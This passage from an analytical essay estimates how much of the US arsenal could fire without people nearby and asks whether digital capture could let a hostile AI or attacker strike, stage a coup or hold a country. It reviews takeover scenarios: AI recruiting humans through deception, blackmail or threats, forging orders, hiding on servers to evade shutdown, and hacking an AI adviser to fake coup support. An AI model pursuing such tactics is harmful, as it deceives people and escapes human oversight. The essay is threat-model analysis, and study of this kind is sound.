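| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 and was cleared for use in 2019 | Both | Faster, with minimum standards |
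| Integration | Catapults for larger drones break after about 20 launches | Both | Still complex |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Organisational | Some approvals speed up, but commanders keep control |

Four of the eight barriers are organisational, two are mainly physical and two are a mixture. This count does not show whether determined leaders could remove most of the delay, because it does not measure how long each barrier lasts. Steckler did not try to estimate that, and could hardly have done so from interviews.

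Steckler's best evidence is about the Army's culture, which he saw from inside. The Army spent more than a decade trying to make Apache helicopters work with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone. Some units ended up leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. Yet the Army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing the two aircraft. Officers got credit for persisting and had few ways to report that the pairing did not work.

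Steckler's study is mostly about replacing pilots, so it covers only part of the manual work. He expects a larger drone fleet to need more engineers, maintainers and mission planners, even if each aircraft needs fewer operators. He also finds it hard to imagine the military doing without ordinary service members to monitor, maintain and deploy these systems in the near future.

### Could war speed it up?

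War has already shortened some timetables. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a new drone fails, his unit stops using it. The American LUCAS drone went from a contract in summer 2025 to combat in less than a year, although its maker may have had as few as 15 employees. Competition with China could have a similar effect in peacetime if it leads Congress and the Pentagon to accept more failures.

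Steckler also gives counterexamples. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War, and engine trouble destroyed more of them than the enemy did. Ukraine waited 15 months for its first F-16 fighters after Washington agreed to the transfer, then needed several more months to use them consistently. He concludes that a major war would lower most of the barriers, but perhaps too late for the military to benefit. He also expects such a war to favour cheap, simple drones with human pilots over more autonomous ones.

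Most of the fast examples involve building new weapons rather than replacing the people who prepare them. LUCAS reached combat quickly, but it still needs a launch crew. Ukraine's ground robots are a better precedent for rapidly automating physical work because they took over supply runs that had become too dangerous for drivers.

Armed forces may therefore automate the most dangerous jobs next. Sailors are at risk when they refuel a drone ship in rough water, as are soldiers who leave a bunker to arm a quadcopter, so armed forces have a strong reason to hand both jobs to machines. They have less reason to automate the preparation of long-range drones far behind the front, because that work is safer and needs few people.

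## An estimate of the share, with the arithmetic shown

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of a whole arsenal could fire without people nearby. The closest public figures are old and cover only aircraft. PRI (2012), an American radio network, reported that drones made up 31 percent of U.S. military aircraft, but its counts of 7,494 drones and 10,767 crewed aircraft work out to 41 percent.

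Few of those drones could attack. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists 7,454, most of them Ravens, small surveillance drones that soldiers launch by hand. Only 241 were types that could carry out strikes, about 1 percent of all drones and crewed aircraft combined.

The estimate below is therefore new. It uses public counts where they exist and round guesses elsewhere, so the ranges matter more than any single number. It covers American conventional forces as they stood before the war with Iran began in February 2026, because outsiders know more about that arsenal than about China's or Russia's.

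### Sorting the weapons into groups

| Class of weapon | Group | Low count | High count | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic guns and short-range missile mounts on ships | 1 | 200 | 400 | Assumed |
| Missile-defence launchers on land | 1 or 2 | 350 | 700 | Mostly assumed |
| Launch cells on ships and submarines | 1 or 2 | 9,000 | 9,900 | Public counts |
| Driverless missile trucks | 2 | 10 | 50 | Assumed |
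| Large armed drones | 3 | 300 | 500 | Assumed |
| Small attack drones | 3 | 10,000 | 340,000 | Purchase plans |
| Combat aircraft | 4 | 2,400 | 3,100 | Public counts |
| Attack helicopters | 4 | 800 | 1,000 | Assumed |
| Tanks | 4 | 2,600 | 4,100 | Public counts |
| Other armoured vehicles with a cannon | 4 | 2,000 | 4,000 | Assumed |
| Howitzers and rocket launchers | 4 | 2,000 | 3,500 | Assumed |
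| Warships and submarines | 4 | 220 | 220 | Public count |

CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* gives the high count of launch cells and also counts 219 American warships. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the low count of nearly 9,000 cells for the U.S. Navy. Submarines may explain the gap. They hold 1,168 of the cells in the CSIS count, which is about 8,700 without them.

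Some launchers could belong in either Group 1 or Group 2, because one launch cell may hold an air-defence missile that the ship can fire in an automatic mode while the next holds a land-attack missile that needs a command. Navies keep the mix secret, so the shares below add the two groups together.

### Four shares of one arsenal

The lowest share in each row of the next table combines the low count for Groups 1 and 2 with the high count for everything else. The highest share does the reverse.

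| Unit | Groups 1 and 2 | Whole arsenal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 360–750 | 11,100–16,800 | 2–7% |
| Launchers | 9,560–11,050 | 21,200–25,800 | 37–52% |
| Munitions | 4,300–12,000 | 1.2–3.8 million | 0.1–1% |
| Destructive weight (tonnes) | 400–1,400 | 69,000–222,000 | 0.2–2% |

Among platforms, only land-based launchers and driverless trucks count towards Groups 1 and 2, because ships' guns and launch cells are parts of a crewed ship. The munition count includes small drones, in line with the Pentagon's decision to treat them as ammunition.

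The launcher count includes each gun and missile cell on a ship separately, but treats every aircraft, tank and howitzer as one launcher. This overstates the ships' share, since a bomber can carry dozens of weapons.

**Munitions.** The numerator is the number of missiles already loaded. The launch cells hold 3,600 to 8,900 if 40 to 90 percent of them are full, and the launchers on land add 700 to 3,100. The 3,100 limit comes from the stock of interceptors rather than the number of launchers. Small Wars Journal gives a prewar stock of 2,330 modern Patriot interceptors, and CSIS's *Last Rounds?* allows for up to 400 older ones. CSIS also counts eight batteries of THAAD, a longer-range missile defence, each with six launchers of eight interceptors, or 384 in all.

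The denominator is mostly guesswork. It includes 1 to 3 million artillery shells, 50,000 to 200,000 bombs, 100,000 to 300,000 missiles of all kinds, and the small drones, but excludes cartridges and small cannon rounds.

**Destructive weight** is the weight of bombs, shells and warheads the arsenal could deliver against targets on land or at sea. It excludes interceptors, most of which carry little or no explosive, and smaller missiles and drones, which are too light to change the result much. The loaded weapons that matter are Tomahawks, cruise missiles that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. CSIS estimates that they fill 10 to 50 percent of the cells on destroyers and cruisers. Park, in *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired*, puts the stock in the low 3,000s, too few to fill half the cells across the fleet. So 900 to 3,100 Tomahawks might be loaded,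 and with a 450 kg warhead on each, they could deliver 400 to 1,400 tonnes.

Bombs and shells weigh far more in total. At 450 kg per bomb and 43 kg per shell, the assumed stocks weigh between 65,500 and 219,000 tonnes. Air-launched cruise missiles add little, since Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a prewar stock of 4,400 of the main type, or about 2,000 tonnes. A bomb with a guidance kit carries the same payload as a Tomahawk for a small fraction of the price, so it makes sense for the Pentagon to hold most of its destructive power in bombs. But airmen have to fit each kit and load each bomb by hand.

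### The assumptions that matter most

Small drones can affect the platform share more than anything else. Counting 340,000 of them as Group 3 platforms cuts the share for Groups 1 and 2 to between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. If soldiers instead kept all of them charged and armed in launch boxes, as Ukrainian agents did for Operation Spiderweb, the drones would move to Group 2 and the share would rise to at least 95 percent. No military is known to store drones that way in such numbers, but doing so would require no new technology.

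The munition share depends heavily on whether artillery shells and cannon rounds are counted. Leaving out shells raises it to between 0.5 and 7.5 percent. Adding the 1,500 rounds assumed earlier for each automatic ship gun raises it to between 7 and 35 percent. That last range would be misleading, because the count leaves out similar rounds in depots and because a close-in gun fires many rounds at a single target.

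Uncertainty about tanks and aircraft has little effect by comparison. Using the high tank count instead of the low one lowers the top estimate of the platform share from 6.8 to 6.0 percent.

### Nuclear weapons, counted separately

None of these shares includes nuclear weapons. The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads. Subtracting about 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe leaves about 1,370 on silo and submarine missiles, or 27 percent of its total warheads. The missiles are loaded, but their launch controls require several people to act by hand, so Groups 1 and 2 exclude them.

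### The first salvo

A share of an arsenal doesn't show how many shots an attacker could fire before anyone had to reload. A simple product gives a rough answer:

S = L × r × w × c

- **L** is the number of launchers.
- **r** is the average number of rounds loaded in each.
- **w** is the fraction of launchers in working order.
- **c** is the fraction of the remaining weapons that a remote command could fire with no human act at the site.

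The table applies the formula to the launch cells on ships and submarines, which hold most of the loaded missiles in Groups 1 and 2. It uses two values of r, one for all missiles and one for land-attack missiles only, because interceptors could shoot down aircraft and missiles but most could not hit a building.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 9,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| r, all missiles | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
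| r, land-attack missiles | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| w | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1 |
| **S, all missiles** | **about 110** | **about 1,400** | **about 8,000** |
| **S, land-attack missiles** | **about 27** | **about 430** | **about 2,760** |

For land-attack missiles, the high case is 9,900 × 0.31 × 0.9 × 1. It assumes that every American Tomahawk is aboard a ship or submarine, which is certainly an overestimate. The values of w are guesses too, and allow for broken launchers and ships in long overhauls.

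China's first salvo would be smaller. CSIS puts the Chinese navy's launch cells at about 4,200 and the Lowy Institute puts them at 4,432, so L is less than half the American figure. An IISS report, summarised in the EurAsian Times' *China “Shrinks Gap” With U.S. Navy In Vertical Launch System Capability*, gives a slightly higher share, with China's surface ships passing half of the American total by 2024. CSIS expected China to overtake the United States by 2027 if the trend continued, but the Lowy Institute expects it to reach today's American total only in about 2035.

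### Why c is the least known term

Governments and analysts publish launcher counts, and outsiders can estimate loads and readiness from budgets and audits, but firing procedures are mostly secret. In the table, varying L, r and w together changes the result for all missiles by a factor of less than four. Varying c across the chosen values changes it by a factor of 20, and c could also be zero.

A launch cell belongs in Group 2 because nobody has to stand beside it when it fires. The definition of c is stricter because it also covers people elsewhere at the site, such as a sailor who orders a launch from the ship's combat centre. If every launch needs that sailor to turn a key or press a physical switch, c is zero for the ship. If the order can pass entirely through computers, c could be close to one. Public descriptions of how a ship fires its missiles seldom show which case applies.

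The value of c also differs between weapons and changes over time. India's rule about detaching missile connectors makes c zero for a launcher whose crew follows it, but c rises if an officer forgets to detach them. An automatic mode removes the need for a command to fire, but somebody may first have to switch it on by hand. Crews may also use different settings in port than in war.

Better research may not narrow the range much, because a navy that discovered a high value of c on its own ships would want to lower it and would have no reason to disclose what it had found.

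### How many strikes a real campaign needs

The salvo can be compared with Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Vision of Humanity credits U.S. Central Command with 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, but the figure probably includes allied strikes. An early UNN report, *US and allies launched nearly 900 strikes on Iran*, traces the figure to a Pentagon official quoted by an American correspondent and attributes the strikes to the United States and its partners together.

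Defense One (2026) reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first full day, and Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) reports that Israel announced 500. If the 900 strikes in the first 12 hours were split the same way, about two-thirds of them, or 600, were American.

The American pace then fell, recovered a little and fell again. The table combines those early figures with the roughly 6,000 targets that U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports for 13 days and the total of more than 13,000 in the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026).

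| Period | Targets struck by U.S. forces | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–4 | about 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 5–13 | about 4,000 | 440 |
| Days 14–38 | about 7,000 | 280 |

CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* attributes the slowdown partly to people, because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest, and analysts needed time to find and check new targets.

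Counts of targets, strikes and munitions are easy to confuse. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, warns that one strike can involve several munitions and one target can be struck several times. In *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region*, Admiral Brad Cooper (2026) reported more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days. At a Senate hearing covered by Medill, a journalism school, he gave a figure of 13,629 munitions.

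That is barely more than one munition per target, which looks too low. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says* notes that several munitions typically go to a single target. Cooper may have been counting strikes rather than munitions. The Pentagon has not published how many munitions of each type it used, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026).

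The totals also stop at the ceasefire of 7 April. The Pentagon dates the end of the named operation to 5 May, as LaPorta reported in *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*. But fighting flared up again, and CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* counts 49 Tomahawks fired on 10 June alone.

### The salvo against the campaign

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
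| Land-attack missiles in the first salvo | 27 | 430 | 2,760 |
| Compared with 900 strikes in 12 hours | 3% | 48% | 307% |
| Compared with 13,629 munitions in 38 days | 0.2% | 3% | 20% |

The high case could more than match the opening of the campaign, but not the whole campaign. If American forces used two munitions per target, or about 26,000 in total, the high case's share of the campaign would fall to 11 percent.

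Even the high case spreads its missiles across every ocean, and many of the ships would be out of range of any one country, so a regional estimate is more realistic. According to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition*, the U.S. Navy had 15 destroyers around the Middle East when the war began. At 96 cells each, they had 1,440 cells. Park assumes that two submarines converted to carry cruise missiles were also there. Each holds up to 154 Tomahawks, which brings the total to about 1,750 launchers. This is consistent with Park's statement that 850 missiles would account for around half of the launchers in the region.

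If Tomahawks filled 10 to 50 percent of the destroyers' cells, the region had about 450 to 1,030 of them. The Navy fired more than 1,000 before the ceasefire, so the ships must have carried loads near the top of that range, unless some of them reloaded in port or fresh ships replaced them. With w at 0.9 and c at 1, the largest regional salvo is about 925 missiles, almost exactly the number of strikes in the first 12 hours.

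Crewed aircraft delivered most of the other munitions. Tomahawks made up only about 7 percent of the 13,629 munitions. *All The Weapons A Single Navy Fighter Squadron Launched* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that one Navy squadron of crewed fighters fired hundreds of weapons. After the first few days, American forces used mainly short-range bombs, which are cheap and plentiful but require an aircraft to fly close to the target.

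One-way drones played a small part. Cooper called them "Group 3" drones, a U.S. military size class unrelated to the groups used here. Each carries an 18 kg warhead, so one Tomahawk delivers as much warhead weight as 25 of them.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that the campaign also involved more than 50,000 service members deployed across the region, nearly four for every munition. Many of them defended bases, moved supplies or ran communications, so the ratio doesn't measure the work behind each strike.

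### As magazines empty and faults build up

The American Tomahawk stock shows how quickly a force can use up its loaded weapons. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* estimated that the first six days would reduce the stock to about 2,700 missiles. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* put the loss by the end of the main campaign at about a third of the original stock.

Stocks of air- and ground-launched weapons in the region lasted longer because cargo planes and supply ships could bring more. The warships could not reload their launch cells at sea. CSIS estimated in its study of China's navy that being able to do so would give the U.S. Navy the equivalent of 2,016 extra cells, about 20 percent more.

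Without reloading or repair, even the high-case salvo would last less than a week at the campaign's pace. The next table starts with 2,760 missiles and assumes that one is fired at each target, with the number of targets per day taken from the averages above. The last two columns use the failure formula from the section on staffing, with average times to failure of 1,000 and 100 hours. For simplicity, the calculation applies each day's faults only to the missiles left after that day's firing.

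| End of day | Left with no faults | Left with M = 1,000 hours | Left with M = 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,760 | 1,720 | 1,380 |
| 2 | 1,430 | 1,350 | 830 |
| 3 | 1,090 | 990 | 390 |
| 4 | 760 | 650 | 40 |
| 5 | 320 | 200 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a pace of 900 strikes in 12 hours, or 75 an hour, firing uses up the missiles faster than faults do unless the equipment is very unreliable. The 430 missiles in the middle case would run out in less than six hours, and the 27 in the low case would last about 22 minutes.

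Faults matter more if the launch is delayed. After a week's delay, about 510 of the 2,760 missiles would be usable with M at 100 hours, and about 2,330 with M at 1,000 hours. Real losses would probably be more abrupt than this calculation assumes, because a ship that lost power would lose all its cells at once.

Defensive launchers use up their missiles in the same way, but the rate depends on how often the enemy attacks. The Congressional Research Service cites a news report that American forces had fired about 1,700 Patriot and 200 THAAD interceptors by August. At 48 loaded interceptors per battery, firing 200 would empty just over four of the eight THAAD batteries.

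Factories build missiles too slowly to help during a campaign. The Navy was due to receive 110 Tomahawks in fiscal year 2026, about as many as it fired every four days, on average, during the war. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that the stock will take at least three years to return to its prewar level.

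## Does the need for people limit what a digital seizure could achieve?

An attacker who could fire only the weapons that happened to be loaded would run out within a week at the pace of a major campaign, and perhaps within hours. That seems to rule out taking over a country through digital capture. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Most weapons need people to load, fuel, arm, crew or repair them.
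2. An attacker with only digital control cannot supply those people.
3. The weapons that can fire without them are too few, or last too briefly, to win power and hold it.

If all three claims are true, nobody could take and keep a country through its military computers alone. An objector needs to refute only one of them to undermine the argument.

The estimates for the American arsenal support the first premise. The share that could fire without people nearby is small by every measure except launchers, which are useless once empty.

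Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI could let a very small group take over a country. Yet it concedes that current military systems are neither autonomous enough nor common enough for hacking to produce a coup. This concession is somewhat more credible because it makes the report's own warning less urgent.

### Hiring people and winning allies

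Other writers doubt that an attacker would lack people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems without bodies, about as capable as skilled humans, working together against humanity. They could earn money to rent property, and they could recruit human helpers through deception, blackmail, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later.

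Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the number of copies an attacker could run. He assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and takes far more computing power to train than to run. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year, over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could not lift bombs themselves, but they could spend a great deal of time on the people who do. With 300 million copies, the attacker could assign 6,000 to each of the 50,000 service members deployed for the campaign against Iran.

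Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky thanks for discussing the essay, gave a similar answer in Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview. He said an AI could steal money, as North Korea's government does, and hire people over the internet under false pretences. He thought the stolen money could pay for a limited number of illicit jobs, but not for a national army.

An attacker with ten billion dollars could pay 50,000 people $200,000 each for a year, so finding people with the right skills and access would be a bigger obstacle than wages. Most people who know how to load a cruise missile already work for the armed forces or their contractors, and the missiles are inside guarded bases that a new hire could not simply enter. The attacker would have to bribe or fool people who already had access.

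Shulman puts more weight on deals with governments. An AI could offer advanced technology to a country that had fallen behind, in return for workers, factories and protection, and point out that another government would accept if this one refused. He cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which small bands of Spaniards used better weapons to win battles and attracted local peoples who resented Aztec rule. Those allies supplied the overwhelming majority of the fighters, and the Spaniards later subjugated them too.

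The conquest shows that a small force can gain an army by choosing its allies well, but the Spaniards were there in person and could prove their strength in battle. A digital attacker would have to win a government's trust remotely. Patel doubted that even China or Russia would accept such a bargain. Shulman replied that the AI could combine offers with threats, including threats against individual leaders, and could negotiate better than any human. No government is known to have faced such an offer, so there is little evidence about whether one would accept.

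If a foreign army knowingly fought for the attacker, the case would no longer count as digital capture. The difference matters to defenders because moving troops and building factories takes time, and other governments can see much of it happening.

### Soldiers who follow forged orders

An attacker would find it much easier to deceive people than to hire them or bargain with them. Trained soldiers are already at their posts and receive many of their orders by computer, so an attacker could use them by sending orders that looked genuine. American ammunition troops can build and load a standard set of bombs without knowing the target, and the drivers in Operation Spiderweb apparently delivered armed drones without knowing what they were carrying.

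Larger operations give more people a chance to notice a deception. Suppose each person independently has a probability p of spotting the forgery and stopping the work. The chance that none of n people does so is (1 − p)^n. The table uses group sizes from earlier sections and two invented values of p.

| People involved | Nobody stops it, p = 0.1% | Nobody stops it, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (a Reaper loading team) | 99.7% | 97% |
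| 76 (maintainers for one drone patrol) | 93% | 47% |
| 300 (a destroyer's crew) | 74% | 5% |
| 50,000 (the campaign against Iran) | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Real people do not act independently. A convincing order could fool everyone who reads it, especially in crews that have learned to trust their software, like the Patriot crews of 2003. Someone who notices a problem may also be unable to stop the others, as one officer says he was during India's accidental missile launch. But one suspicious sergeant could also alert a whole base by telephone.

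Whether a crew can be deceived also depends on what it is ordered to do. A crew might load missiles for a supposed exercise without question, but it would probably call headquarters if ordered to fire at its own capital. After the first strike, every unit would have reason to question its orders. Deception would therefore be more useful for preparing a first salvo than for reloading after it.

In the salvo formula's middle case, about 430 land-attack missiles could fire. If forged orders first led crews to load every available Tomahawk (raising r from 0.2 to 0.31) and repair more of the launchers (raising w from 0.75 to 0.9), the salvo would grow to about 800. That would still be only about 6 percent of the munitions American forces reported using against Iran.

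Soldiers can also refuse orders. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. In Filan's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal to it too. Soldiers with this loyalty would probably refuse an order they recognised as illegal, but they would carry out a forged order that looked lawful.

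Some nuclear specialists have raised the same problem in interviews with NTI (2025), a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Of the 32 experts interviewed, some worried that keeping a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient for nuclear security, because AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. If they are right, requiring people to launch nuclear missiles by hand protects against an intruder who sends a command, but less well against one who can convince those people that an attack is under way.

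Crews who realised what was happening could disconnect their weapons from the network. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that people could simply unplug the servers on which a hostile AI runs. He replies that the AI could secure an "AI headquarters", property held for it by human allies, or could hide on a company's servers while all its work appeared normal. These tactics might keep the AI running, but they would not reconnect a launcher that its crew had unplugged. But a unit that cuts its links also loses genuine orders and warnings, so crews might hesitate if they thought a foreign enemy was about to attack.

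The premise that an attacker cannot supply people is weakest for someone who already holds office. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. A president who used hacking to paralyse hostile units could give the other units real orders in person. If those soldiers knowingly took part, it would be an ordinary coup with digital help, and a shortage of people would no longer limit it much.

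An outsider would have a harder time. Forged orders could probably get soldiers to do some work before an attack, but keeping thousands of them working for weeks afterwards would take deception on an unprecedented scale.

### Four aims that need different amounts of force

Whether the weapons that can fire unattended are "too few" depends on what the attacker wants to do with them.

| Aim | What it takes | Handwork needed once it begins | Does the lack of people prevent it today? |
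|---|---|---|---|
| One destructive strike | Loaded weapons that accept a remote command | None | No, but it limits the size |
| Disabling a force | Access to software, links or power | Possibly none | No |
| A coup | Visible force in the capital, while other units stay out | Hours or days of it | Probably, unless the attacker finds allies |
| Lasting control of a population | Armed force, policing and supplies for years | Constant | Yes |

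**A destructive strike** would not require reloading the launchers. In the middle case, 430 missiles would carry about 190 tonnes of warheads. Even in the low case, 27 missiles would carry about 12 tonnes, which could wreck several important buildings. A strike would be impossible only if every launch required a person at the site to act.

A small strike on another country could also start a war, a danger that India's accidental launch raised. If the victim retaliated, its own crews would load and fire the weapons, so the attacker would need no crews of its own. The war would be very destructive, but it would not put the attacker in charge of either country.

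Disabling a force may need no physical steps. Missing software alone can ground a jet, as it did some new F-35s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, notes that cyberattacks on automated forces, unlike other kinds of warfare, can give the attacker control of the forces as well as disable them. The need for manual work makes captured weapons less useful, but it does not stop an attacker from disabling the rest.

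Disabling most of a force would also make a small captured share more important. Suppose an attacker can use a share s of a country's platforms and disables a fraction d of the others. The attacker's share of the platforms that still work is then

s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − d))

Suppose 5 percent of platforms can fire without crews and an attacker seizes all of them. Its share of the platforms that still work is about 10 percent if it disables half of the others, 34 percent if it disables nine-tenths, and 84 percent if it disables 99 percent. So a low share of weapons that can fire without crews is less reassuring if the attacker can also disable most of the rest.

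The formula leaves out two advantages the defenders would have. Soldiers' rifles have no network connection, so an attacker who disabled every tank and aircraft would still face a large number of armed people. The defenders also have mechanics, who could restart generators, replace computers and return some weapons to manual control. An attacker without people could not repair anything, so its advantage would be greatest in the first hours and would probably shrink after that.

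### What the few battalions relied on

Coups may need much less force than wars. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and says that some succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions of 600 soldiers each would be less than 2 percent of an army of 100,000. If so few soldiers can take a country, capturing a small share of an arsenal might seem to be enough.

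Davidson explained to Filan how such a minority can win, drawing on the book *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers do not want to fight their colleagues, so in a crisis they try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore need to convince the rest of the military that they have already won. They typically seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings to make the claim believable. They also commonly gather the top officers in one room, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects.

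A simple calculation shows why belief matters so much. Suppose a commander who resists a successful coup suffers a loss R, and one who accepts a coup that then fails suffers a loss A. If the commander thinks that the coup will succeed with probability p, accepting it is the safer choice when

p > A / (A + R)

If backing a failed coup is as bad for a commander as opposing a successful one, the commander accepts the new rulers once success seems more likely than not. If backing a failed coup is three times as bad, the estimated probability of success has to exceed 75 percent. Each commander's estimate depends on what the others seem to be doing, so there are two stable outcomes. Either all the commanders stay with the government or all accept the new rulers, because each expects the others to do the same.

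Davidson gives the example of a plotter with a tenth of the military. The plotter storms the main buildings, threatens the key commanders to keep them quiet, and gives the impression of wide support. The other nine-tenths might prefer the old government, but they never find out that they agree with one another.

Part of carrying out a coup is controlling information, which a digital attacker might do very well. It could block messages between loyal units and forge announcements from generals. Forethought imagines a military that depends on a single AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser, which then tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

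Even in that scenario, officers then go out and secure the government buildings. The historical battalions put soldiers where anyone in the capital could see them, which a broadcast cannot do. In Singh's account, as Davidson relays it, plotters avoid wild exaggeration because their claims have to fit what people can observe. A commander who hears that the army has taken the parliament can send someone to look, and p falls if there are no soldiers outside.

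Captured missiles would be a poor substitute for troops. A Tomahawk can destroy a ministry but cannot occupy it, arrest a minister or stand guard at a radio station. Commanders would also want to know whom they were being asked to join, so an anonymous attacker would need a human figurehead or a very convincing impersonation of one.

The premise about too few weapons is badly worded for coups, because the attacker lacks people on the street rather than firepower. A salvo of several hundred missiles has more destructive power than a few infantry battalions, but more missiles would not make up for the missing people. Armed ground robots might, if an army had enough of them in its capital, but they are still rare.

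The history of coups is also a limited guide to rich democracies. Davidson told Filan that military coups are very rare there, partly because soldiers expect one another to uphold the law. In the formula, this means commanders start with a very low p, and an attacker would have to raise it a lot before anyone checked.

### Holding a country

People who seize power still need others to cooperate afterwards so that they can govern. Davidson gave Filan an example from Ghana, where soldiers who had taken power in a coup later handed it back to a more democratic government because of widespread discontent. The soldiers had the weapons, but they could not make the country function while so much of society refused to cooperate. Davidson thinks that sufficiently powerful AI could change this by doing the work of people who refuse.

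Patel put a similar objection to Shulman, pointing out that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had outlasted a far better-armed United States. Shulman answered that American technology could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but American forces could not suppress an insurgency within their legal and ethical limits. He expects AI to be extremely good at suppressing insurgencies, because it could watch people through billions of phones and cameras and would not have to respect the same limits.

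Software could take over surveillance more easily than any other part of the job. But once a rebel is found, somebody or something still has to make the arrest or fire the weapon. At present that means police officers, soldiers or drones that people have armed by hand. Shulman's scenario also begins after a government has surrendered and the AI controls the skies, so it mainly concerns how an AI could keep power it already has.

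People would keep power stations, water supplies and phone networks running for their own use, and an attacking AI could draw on the same electricity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a slower route that needs no attack, in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI and come to depend on it until they have no realistic way to take control back. The need for people to load weapons would not prevent that outcome, because this route would not require firing any.

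### Extinction is a different test

The best-known sceptical study of AI and weapons was limited to human extinction, so a catastrophe that left some people alive did not count. Michael Vermeer describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues at RAND, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

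The team concluded that even if AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and resulting nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. Assuming that AI could launch them all greatly favors the attacker, since people would first have to mount or load most of the warheads.

RAND was less reassuring about the other two threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's researchers as unable to rule out extinction through disease. It also quotes their finding that deliberately heating the climate could cause extinction, though they were unsure how AI would contribute.

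According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. The AI would need human help at the start but would have to manage without any by the end, because it would have to find the last survivors after society had collapsed. Someone who wanted to rule a country would not have to manage without human help, since a ruler can leave the maintenance workers alive and at work.

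A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published a rebuttal titled *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. The group argued that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control, and that once in control it could cause extinction at any pace and by any method. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The group also objected that RAND had no good reason to assume an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

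The Observatory is right that surrender takes far less destruction than extinction does. The missiles in the middle case would carry roughly twice the weight of the bombs that fell on Rotterdam. But the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had troops in Rotterdam, so the Dutch surrendered to soldiers who could occupy the country the next day. Bombing without an invasion has a much weaker record of forcing governments to surrender. Rotterdam therefore doesn't show that a conqueror can do without people on the ground.

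The rebuttal answers this in part by suggesting that an AI could hack banks and hire people, or manipulate what people believe until they no longer resist. It acknowledges that these scenarios are speculative and that calculations could not settle them. One reader defended RAND in the comments, arguing that the researchers had deliberately limited their study to methods that could kill everyone.

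That defence is fair, but it limits what the study can show about a seizure of power. If a nuclear war killed 99 percent of the world's eight billion people, 80 million would survive, and this would not be an extinction under RAND's test. The Observatory also points out that the full study treats two of its three routes to AI-caused nuclear use as serious risks: deception of people with launch authority, and unauthorised control of nuclear systems. RAND's nuclear finding is mainly about the effects of the weapons, so it gives little reason to think human steps would prevent their use.

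Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes that each need their own argument. By that standard, the need for people to load weapons is a reasonable objection to some scenarios in which an attacker takes power by force. It matters much less for extinction through disease, which would not involve an arsenal.

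### Before and after forces automate

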